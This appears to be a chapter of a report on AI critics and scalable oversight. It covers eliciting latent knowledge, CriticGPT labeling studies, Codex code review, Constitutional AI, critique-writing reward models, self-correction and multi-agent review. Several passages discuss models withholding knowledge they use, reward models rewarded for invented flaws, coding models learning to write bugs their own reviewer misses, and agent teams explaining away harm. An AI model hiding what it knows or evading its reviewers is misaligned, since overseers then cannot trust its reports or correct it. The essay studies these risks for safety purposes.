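A critic that suspects a flaw can sometimes raise a useful objection even if it can't identify an error. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a testing procedure in which a critic may object that an answer can't be checked with reasonable effort. The critic has to point to the obstacle, such as an undefined symbol or an unjustified major claim. This is a more exact form of Leike's proposal to put the burden of proof on the answering model. Such an objection works for a proof with a missing step, but it would not have helped with the "/safedir" function, because every line is easy to read and the flaw lies in a directory that the code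 never mentions.

### Latent knowledge

The gap is most worrying when the fact left out would be simple to state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this case with a version of Christiano's story about staged videos, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond can still get the best rating if it leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera. But to forecast that picture correctly, the system's predictor must somehow have taken the theft into account. Information like this, which the model uses but does not report, is called latent knowledge.

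The obvious remedy is to ask. Developers could add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases in which people know what happened. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

| Reporter | How it answers | Answer in simple cases | Answer after the hidden theft |
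|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms | correct | "No" |
| Human simulator | works out what a person would conclude from the video | correct | "Yes" |

Both fit the training data equally well, unless the human answers in it contain mistakes. In that case the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

The same ambiguity affects a critic that earns a reward whenever a labeler confirms its comment. It might learn to report every flaw it detects, or only what labelers are likely to accept. These two behaviors would look alike on code that labelers understand.

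Better assistants might help people check harder cases and so train the reporter on them. But Christiano had already argued that ordinary training may produce knowledge that assistants cannot pass on. Christiano and colleagues think this could happen even if debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling all work as intended. Their example is a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computing power than training one to predict its shape. A developer with only enough computing power to train the predictor would have no assistant able to explain what the predictor had learned.

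This is again an argument about the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that someone would find a solution. But better-written critiques would not remove the limit illustrated by the vault story, because "The diamond is gone" is already a clear critique. The difficulty is finding a way to train the model to report it when nobody can check.

Some evidence suggests that models detect errors without mentioning them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers inserted errors into this reasoning, and the models sometimes gave the correct final answer anyway. The researchers could also tell from the models' internal activity whether a run contained an inserted error. In principle, a developer could use such a signal to find flaws that a critic leaves out.

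However, the models almost never recovered from errors they had made themselves. The recovery rate was 1.9% for one model on grade-school mathematics problems and below 1% in every other case. An inserted error may stand out because it conflicts with what the model would have written, while one of its own fits the rest of its reasoning. A detector developed on inserted errors could therefore miss the model's own errors, which matter most in practice.

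## Critics in OpenAI's labeling and in code review

A critic's comment affects the trained model only if a labeler accepts it and changes a rating that is then used in training. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT on June 27, 2024, it wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline" and that it planned to scale up the research and put it into practice. The announcement did not include a completion date, the share of labeling that critics would cover, or results from a model trained on the new labels.

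OpenAI wrote in the announcement that people who review ChatGPT's code with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is how often other labelers preferred the critiques written with help, and it doesn't measure how accurately anyone rated the code. OpenAI also acknowledged that labelers sometimes make mistakes after reading about a hallucinated bug, and that even an expert with a model's help might misjudge an extremely complex answer.

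### Answers that a labeler had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues did try CriticGPT on real training data. They ran it, without its search procedure, on a large set of ChatGPT answers that labelers had rated "flawless." Most of the tasks did not involve code, which CriticGPT had learned to critique. Whenever a critique named a problem, labelers reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, they indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second labeler rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

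It is tempting to conclude that critiques help labelers find four times as many bad answers. But the 6% is a share of all the "flawless" answers, while the 24% is a share of only those the critic flagged. McAleese and colleagues do not report how many it flagged, and the comparison depends on that number:

| Share of "flawless" answers flagged | Marked down with critiques, per 1,000 answers | Marked down by an unaided second labeler, per 1,000 answers |
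|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 60 |
| 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 100% | 240 | 60 |

If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, the 24% of those that labelers found to be bad would be 6% of the total, the same as without critiques. The critic would still have saved labelers a lot of work, because they would have found 60 bad answers by reviewing 250 instead of 1,000. McAleese and colleagues also found that labelers caught more problems, and saw fewer hallucinated ones, when they started with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest. So critics seem useful for choosing which answers to review, whether or not they also help during the review.

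The labelers in the two tests also saw different things. If unaided labelers would mark down 60 of 1,000 answers, including 30 of the 250 that the critic flags, they would mark down 12% of the flagged answers. Half of the 24% would then come from the critic's choice of answers, and the other half from reading the critiques. Some of that second half could be good answers that labelers marked down because they believed a false complaint.

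McAleese and colleagues report finding "hundreds of errors" in the training data. Labelers confirmed those errors, but they could see the critiques when they did so. A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of labelers, show the critiques to only one group, and have experts settle the disagreements.

### The missing experiment

The critiques are ultimately meant to help train better models. McAleese and colleagues state that the ideal test would compare models trained with RLHF on labels made with and without critiques. They did not run it because of the cost, and assumed instead that labelers who catch more bugs produce data that leads to a better model. At fifty minutes per review, 10,000 reviews would take more than 8,000 hours, and the experiment needs two sets of reviews.

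The assumption is reasonable, but better labels do not improve a model in proportion. In the earlier "/safedir" example, labelers chose the flawed function over the secure one 80% of the time. Suppose a critic now names the flaw in some of the comparisons, and labelers who see its comment choose the secure function 90% of the time:

| Comparisons in which the critic names the flaw | Secure function wins | Secure function's lead in reward score |
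|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.4 |
| 20% | 34% | −0.7 |
| 40% | 48% | −0.1 |
| 60% | 62% | +0.5 |
| 80% | 76% | +1.2 |

The critic has more than doubled the share of correct labels, to 40%, but the reward model still scores the flawed function slightly higher, so training still favors that function, though much more weakly. A somewhat better critic would reverse the ranking. A developer cannot tell from a count of the additional bugs that labelers catch whether enough labels are correct to reverse it.

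McAleese and colleagues give one reason to doubt their own assumption, which is that critics may add consistent biases. In the encryption example, CriticGPT objected to the library name `Crypto`. If it did so every time and labelers believed it, the answering model would learn to avoid a correct line of code. A critic can give the same odd opinion to every labeler, whereas one labeler's odd opinion has little effect among thousands of labels.

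CriticGPT and ChatGPT also started from the same partly trained model, so they may miss the same errors. A labeler who relies on CriticGPT may then stop catching those errors.

### When help makes people's errors more like the model's

Shi, Christ and colleagues (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026) measured an effect of this kind, although they gave people help other than critiques. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible deception by AI models, and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. Some people saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason. Others worked with a Gemini model that split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

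For each item, the researchers took the most common answer among three people:

| Help | Correct overall | Correct where the model was wrong, without help | Correct where the model was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – | – |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but their accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points on items the model had answered correctly, so overall accuracy barely changed. This is a bad result for someone who already has the model's answer, because people are most useful where the model is wrong. On unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

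Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues showed the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence. But when the model's top choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of items and 16% on another. With subtasks, people mostly reviewed answers the model had already filled in. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model supplied 96% of the subtask answers.

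These comparisons are observational, so Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the differences. A critique that points to a specific flaw might also make people more skeptical of the model's answer. But if the critic misses the same flaw as the answering model, the omission could have the same effect as a wrong suggestion.

AI help can distort a model's evaluation as well as its training. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. People who saw a language model's suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key, models appeared to perform much better. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

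The missing experiment would compare a model trained on assisted labels with one trained on unaided labels. If the people judging the results used the same critic as the labelers, the first model could win just by making mistakes that the critic misses. The comparison therefore needs a separate standard, such as hidden tests for code or experts who never see the critiques.

### The closest published comparison

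The company Skywork AI has tested how help for labelers affects a reward model, one step before the model that answers users. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the same labelers compared pairs of answers in three ways. The researchers added each set of labels to the same starting data, trained a reward model and averaged its scores on several benchmarks:

| What the labelers had | Reward model's score | Gain over the starting data |
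|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes by language models on how to judge the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and leading language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The labelers worked on a different set of pairs each time. In a check beforehand, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the notes alone could be mostly chance. The gain from the full procedure is much larger than 0.6 points.

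It is encouraging evidence for giving labelers tools, but we can learn little about critiques from it. The labelers had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run code to check whether it worked. They could consult models but had to make the decisions themselves. Much of the gain may come from searching and testing, which supply evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion. That would fit the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which quotations helped people more than the AI's verdicts did.

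A higher reward-model score also doesn't guarantee a better language model. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on a single benchmark, because gains on RewardBench often failed to carry over to other tests. A small version of the missing experiment would probably be affordable. Each labeled pair in their work took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, so 10,000 pairs would cost between $1,000 and $7,000. However, these judgments were far quicker than the code reviews in the CriticGPT study, and critiques should matter most for slow, difficult judgments.

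### What happened to OpenAI's plan

OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, which built CriticGPT, before announcing the model. It had set up the team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems that might become more capable than people, and had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company disbanded the team in May 2024 and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned.

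About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to the computing power it was promised and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". None of these sources linked the shortage to CriticGPT, but it is relevant because the CriticGPT paper gives cost as the reason for leaving out its most important experiment.

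More of the people behind the idea left OpenAI that summer. Fortune (2024) named Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, who had both worked on the 2022 critique models, and cofounder John Schulman. Leike, Schulman and Wu had written the August 2022 plan that made AI help for human evaluators a central part of OpenAI's alignment research, and all three left within about two years of publishing it.

OpenAI kept working on critics after the departures. Maja Trębacz, who had designed CriticGPT's search procedure, went on to work on a critic for programmers. She and her coworkers described it in December 2025 in a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). They write that CriticGPT influenced their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", since OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks.

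They make this remark while discussing code review, so it may mean only that CriticGPT could not review changes to large programs. It does not settle whether labelers ever used CriticGPT or a successor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported a lack of documented production use, but that does not settle the question either, because a company can use critics without publishing the fact. Google DeepMind's work also leaves open whether Google's labelers use critics. Jain and colleagues used real answers from Gemini but recruited their participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, so their paper does not show how Google labels its training data.

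According to the 2025 post, OpenAI also relies on automated checks, some of them done by models, to reduce errors at scale when it trains models to write code. The results of these checks go into the training signal without passing through a labeler.

### Which comments are worth a programmer's time

OpenAI's newer critic is part of Codex, the company's coding agent. It reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other programmers usually check before accepting. Its comments go to the programmer responsible for the change, who can fix the problem, ignore the comment or argue with it.

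Trębacz and colleagues found that a slow or noisy reviewer is not much use, because programmers will stop using it. They therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a programmer needs 15 minutes to check any comment and that a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes on an unnecessary change. The reviewer should then make a comment only if it is sufficiently likely to be right:

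| Problem | Time saved by fixing it now | Chance of being right above which a comment is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 4 hours | 17% |
| Moderate bug | 1 hour | 50% |
| Spelling mistake in a private notebook | 6 minutes | never |

The last row shows why even a correct comment can be a bad one, and the first shows why a reviewer should sometimes raise a serious suspicion that is probably wrong. How much to report depends on the program, and teams can give the reviewer their own instructions.

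A missed flaw can do much more harm in training than in code review, because the model may learn to repeat it in many later programs. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept more false alarms from the checks they use in training. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real software often has to guess what the programmer intended. A single critic used for both jobs could do both badly. For example, a model trained too hard to satisfy an oversensitive critic might learn to write overly cautious code.

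The reviewer also needs to see more than the lines that changed. If a programmer changes a function to expect a waiting time in milliseconds instead of seconds, the new lines may be correct, but an unchanged file may still pass the time in seconds. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines can't find this bug, and it may invent problems that the rest of the program rules out. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and let it run programs, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

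### How often programmers act on the comments

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on those pull requests that led to a change in the code | 46% |
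| Comments on pull requests written by people that led to a change | 53% |
| Comments overall that led to a change | 52.7% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | over 80% |

These figures are much better evidence of everyday usefulness than a test with inserted bugs, because the programmers had their own work to finish and no reason to please a researcher. They changed their code in response to about half of the comments. But that rate does not measure how many comments were correct. A programmer may accept an unnecessary suggestion because Codex can make the change in seconds, or may postpone fixing a real problem.

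In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), Trębacz said that the very experienced software engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments struggled to tell whether a comment was right when the code was not their own. Even with her own code, she several times thought a comment was wrong and found out only after an hour of investigating that Codex was right.

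This weakens the claim that critiques are easy to check. A "/safedir2" test takes a minute, but a programmer may need to understand two parts of a large system to check a comment about how they interact. Checking the comment may still take less time than finding the bug without help, which is all a critique needs to achieve. A labeler with a fixed time limit and no knowledge of the system would probably have rejected the comments that took Trębacz an hour.

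Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computation the reviewer needs, using problems that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. This is more encouraging than McAleese and colleagues' experiment with competition problems, in which a single critique was not enough against a program chosen from many attempts. But the test includes only problems that a similar model had already found. The reviewer also did consistently better on code by people than on code by Codex, and its results on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation.

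### Oversight of AI or quality control

Much of this is ordinary quality control, and a company would want an AI code reviewer even if it trusted its coding models completely. Programmers reviewed one another's code long before language models existed, and OpenAI's tool reviews code written by both people and AI. OpenAI tunes it to save programmers' time and judges it partly by whether they like its comments.

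Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless present it as a safety measure, arguing that developers cannot assume a code-writing system is trustworthy. They expect it to work alongside other defenses, such as monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions. The argument is strongest when a person has to approve code written by an AI agent. In that case, the critic helps the person decide whether to accept a model's work, as its supporters proposed in 2018. The decision concerns only a single change to a program, while a labeler's rating affects how the model behaves afterwards.

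Oversight depends on the reviewer catching Codex's errors, including any that Codex might hide. Missed errors are a particular concern because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Saunders and colleagues had accepted the risk of shared gaps in knowledge when they chose such an arrangement in 2022. Trębacz warned in her talk of a further risk, that the model might learn to write code that its own reviews do not flag.

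OpenAI checks for this by comparing how often the reviewer's comments prove useful on code written by Codex (46%) and by people (53%). Trębacz and colleagues consider the rates similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened in any important way, though they admit they have no clean direct measure.

The comparison could easily miss the problem they are worried about. Suppose Codex's changes contain 40 bugs and the reviewer finds 20. If Codex learned to write bugs that are harder to notice, the reviewer might find only 10. Its comments on those 10 would be as good as before, so programmers would act on the same share of them. The number of comments would fall, but it would also fall if Codex wrote fewer bugs.

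Bugs that turn up after a change has been accepted are more informative. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes now need later repairs, but they give no figures, and this measure leaves out bugs that nobody has found. They also see a serious risk that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said programmers at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer in this way, although later bugs suggested this was not yet a big problem.

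She also proposed using programmers' responses as a training signal for recursive reward modeling. This would connect code review to the original plan and provide far more feedback than OpenAI could buy from labelers. But the critic would then learn to make comments that programmers accept. If a programmer dismisses a correct comment because it would take an hour to confirm, the critic would learn to leave such comments out.

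## Critiques read by models instead of people

Developers also use critiques without human labelers, because a model can process far more of them than a person can. A model can criticize its own answer and then revise it, or write a critique to help determine what score an answer should get in training. Labelers don't have to understand or check these critiques, but this also means they don't reject the false ones. The results therefore depend heavily on whether a model can distinguish true critiques from false ones.

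### Revising an answer

The model that Saunders and colleagues trained in 2022 could also revise summaries. To find out whether its critiques improved the revisions, they compared three ways of using it:

| Method | What the model does |
|---|---|
| New answers | writes eight summaries from scratch and keeps the one it considers least likely to be flawed |
| Direct revision | rewrites a summary without a critique |
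| Revision with a critique | writes several critiques, picks the one it considers most helpful, then rewrites the summary |

With both kinds of revision, the model could keep the original summary if it considered the new one worse. Larger models clearly improved their summaries, while small models gained little or nothing. Without the option of keeping the original, small models did exceptionally badly at revising with critiques.

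Even for large models, critiques seemed to help more than a plain request to revise only when the model picked each critique from several, which takes extra computation. Picking the best of eight new summaries took roughly as much computation and worked about as well. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best may have worked better. So it is doubtful that the critiques were worth the extra computation.

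Later work has the same problem. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that simply asking a model again can account for gains researchers had credited to critiques. In Kim and colleagues' writing experiment, asking for a revision without giving a critique produced about a third of the improvement.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic turned self-revision into a training method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain its objections instead of being evasive. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and used no human labels of which answers were harmful.

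In the first stage, a model that is helpful but not yet harmless answers a harmful request, such as one for help with breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers pick a principle at random and ask the model to use it to criticize the answer. The model might write that breaking into the network invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. It then revises the answer to address the critique, and repeats the process with other principles. The researchers then train a model on the revised answers but not on the critiques.

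The second stage is like RLHF, except that a model replaces the human labelers in judging harmfulness. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model chooses the one that fits a principle better. These choices, together with people's choices about which answers are more helpful, train a reward model.

A developer who wants different behavior can change a principle instead of paying for new labels. The principles are also easier to inspect than the thousands of judgments behind an ordinary reward model.

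Bai and colleagues noticed that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. When they left out the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large models did about as well as with it. A large model could improve its answer despite bad critiques that a human labeler would have had to spot and reject.

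The model could already recognize most harmful answers when given a principle about the issue, but a principle may not help it find an obscure bug. A model that overlooks the possibility of a directory called "/safedir2" may still overlook it when given a principle that requires secure code.

### Reward models that write before they score

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and outputs a number. Others write a critique first and base the score on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built one at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters and can judge answers to any kind of request:

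1. It reads the request and one or more answers.
2. It writes a set of principles that a good answer to this request should follow.
3. It writes a critique of the answers based on those principles.
4. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

An early experiment showed why the model had to learn to write good principles. On a difficult set of chat questions, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% of the time with principles it wrote itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, the model they later trained, went from 59.1% to 68.0% with these selected principles. A model in normal use could not select principles this way, because it would need to know the correct verdicts already.

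The training has two stages. In the first, models judge the same answers several times, and the researchers keep the judgments that agree with the known ratings. They discard examples where every judgment was right, because these are too easy. For some judgments, they tell the model in advance which answer is best. With this hint, critiques sometimes skip the reasoning, especially on reasoning tasks. In the second stage, the model is trained with reinforcement learning and receives a reward of +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

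Neither stage checks whether the critique is true. A critique that favors the right answer for the wrong reason earns the full reward, much as DeepSeek's later proof grader could earn its reward by inventing a flaw. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that similarly learns only from the parts of its output that a program can check, such as the scores, and not from its written reasoning. This may be enough if only the score matters, but the reasoning could easily mislead a labeler who relied on it.

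DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers many times. Each time it may think of different principles, and the scores are then added up. A second model, the meta reward model, estimates which judgments are sound so that the system can ignore the rest. In this invented example, the request is to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Answer A is correct, and answer B is a charming story that gets the science wrong:

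| Main principle | Score for A | Score for B | Kept by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 5 | yes |
| Brevity | 5 | 7 | no |
| Clarity for a child | 6 | 7 | yes |
| Friendly tone | 4 | 7 | no |
| **Total of all four** | **23** | **26** | |
| **Total of the two kept** | **14** | **12** | |

Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM with other reward models on four sets of answers. One of them, trained on the same base model with compatible data, gave only a number:

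| Reward model | Average over all four sets | Questions with verifiable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 72.8% | 63.2% |

Writing critiques raised DeepSeek-GRM's average score, and repeating the judgments raised it further. Repetition would not help a reward model that gives only a number, because it would return the same number each time. But the number-only model did better on questions with verifiable answers, even when DeepSeek-GRM made 32 judgments. It also did better on the set that records which answers people preferred, scoring 68.3% against DeepSeek-GRM's best of 67.2%. DeepSeek-GRM's higher average came from the other two sets.

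Liu and colleagues also tested a design in which the model writes a critique and then outputs a separate numerical score. When they ran it repeatedly, the critiques changed a lot but the scores hardly did. A person reading such a critique would learn little about why an answer received its score.

### A model that grades its own answers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-critique to train its model Kimi K2 in 2025. The Kimi website lists mathematics and competition programming as typical tasks with verifiable results, and a research report as a typical task without them. For tasks without verifiable results, K2 writes several answers and compares them in pairs against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. The resulting ranking determines the training reward.

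The general criteria include clarity, a natural conversational style and objectivity. Other criteria are meant to stop the model from rating its own answers too highly. For example, an answer may not begin by complimenting the user or explain why it is good. People also write rubrics for particular kinds of request.

K2's developers keep training its judgment on problems with verifiable results while it learns to answer. They expect this to make it a better judge of other work too. But a model could get better at judging algebra without getting better at judging advice, and no test would reveal the difference on advice.

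The rubrics also introduced a bias by penalizing answers with caveats that they may be wrong and favoring a single, decisive recommendation. The developers warn that K2 may therefore sound too certain when a question has no clear answer.

*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach to agents that write code, search the web or produce finished documents. When a program can verify the result, the reward starts from that check, and a model adds a finer assessment of qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. The developers use several alternative rubrics so that the agent cannot score well just by exploiting one.

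Using different rubrics does not help if the judge has the same weakness under all of them. *Reward Engine* points out that models that judge answers are sensitive to the answers' order and presentation. DeepSeek-GRM's developers shuffle the answers before each judgment, which addresses the order but not the presentation.

### Correcting mistakes without outside information

Self-revision requires a model to find mistakes in an answer it has just written. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that the leading models of the time often could not. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right.

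| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The common-sense questions had five possible answers. Someone who knew from the key that their first answer was wrong, and guessed twice among the other four, would find the right one half the time. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. Most of its apparent gain therefore required no understanding of its mistakes.

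When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own mathematics answers without the answer key, it changed more of them from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues tried several ways of asking for a review, but none helped. They concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from a poor first instruction. In one task, a model had to write a text using a long list of concepts. In the earlier research, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

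Results from newer models contradict the main finding. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help* (2026) reports that having models review and revise their own answers improved results across tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning and word games. The gains were most consistent where answers were easy to verify. Some stronger models gained little, and some weaker ones lacked the ability to make useful revisions. The study did not test whether self-correction works better than other uses of the same computation, such as a vote among several attempts.

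Training has helped models get better at correcting themselves, though it doesn't always work. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reported that some leading models still struggled to correct themselves, and it listed several methods that train the skill. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways in which imitating corrections can fail. A model may learn to fix the errors of the model that supplied the examples but not its own, or it may write a good first answer and then hardly revise it. Reinforcement learning also needs some existing reasoning ability to build on. When the researchers applied it to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, the models did not learn to correct themselves in Korean.

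The clearest change is in mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians (2026) write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". A model could hardly write long proofs reliably if it never noticed its own mistakes. But some of the success comes from outside help. For OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, the model exchanged drafts with ChatGPT, partly to verify them, and for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts.

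### When agents review one another

Several copies of a model can also criticize one another. Huang and colleagues tested this with three copies of GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics. After two rounds of debate, which took nine answers, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote among nine separate answers, without any critiques, reached 88.2%.

In 2026, teams of AI agents write whole programs, and the agents can review one another's work before anyone uses it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reviews make a team act as safely as a single agent. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

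The agents were told to write a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. With the strongest models, the team's program caught a much smaller share of cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For two less capable models, it was between 1 and 5 points.

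Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and reviews by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six arrangements reliably closed the gap.

The manager had divided the program into eight parts, and each part could look fine while the whole program sent too many sick patients home. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice harm, or to try to fix the harm they noticed. Some left it to another agent or explained it away. Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviors, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

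The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Together they raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Reviews were also unreliable in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, but the same behaviors explained less of the gap there.

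All the agents were Claude models, and both tasks measured how agents chose between conflicting goals, so the study provides little evidence about how well agents find bugs in one another's code. It does show that in a team of agents, someone has to assign the job of acting on a serious objection. When a critic works with a labeler, that job clearly belongs to the labeler, who reads the critique and also has to rate the whole answer.

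### Checks that need no judgment

A computer can check some kinds of work without relying on anyone's opinion. Tests check a program only on the inputs that someone thought to try, while a machine-checked proof covers every case. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel verifies each step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since nobody can personally verify every result.

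AI models now write many such proofs. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Someone still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Xena illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it still accepts the statement as meaningful.

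A subtler problem is that a proof can be correct but establish less than the paper's main result. This affects around 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. One of the papers deals with Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem.

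An expert can usually check a statement quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system from the company Axiom proved, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to state. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, an important family. A critic could help here, because a mathematician could confirm a specific error in a definition without reading the proof.

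The kernel can also contain bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean now includes several additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of consistency. Its developer, Breitner (2026), recounts in *Riemann con leche* that the Lean community used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

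### Work that tests and proofs do not cover

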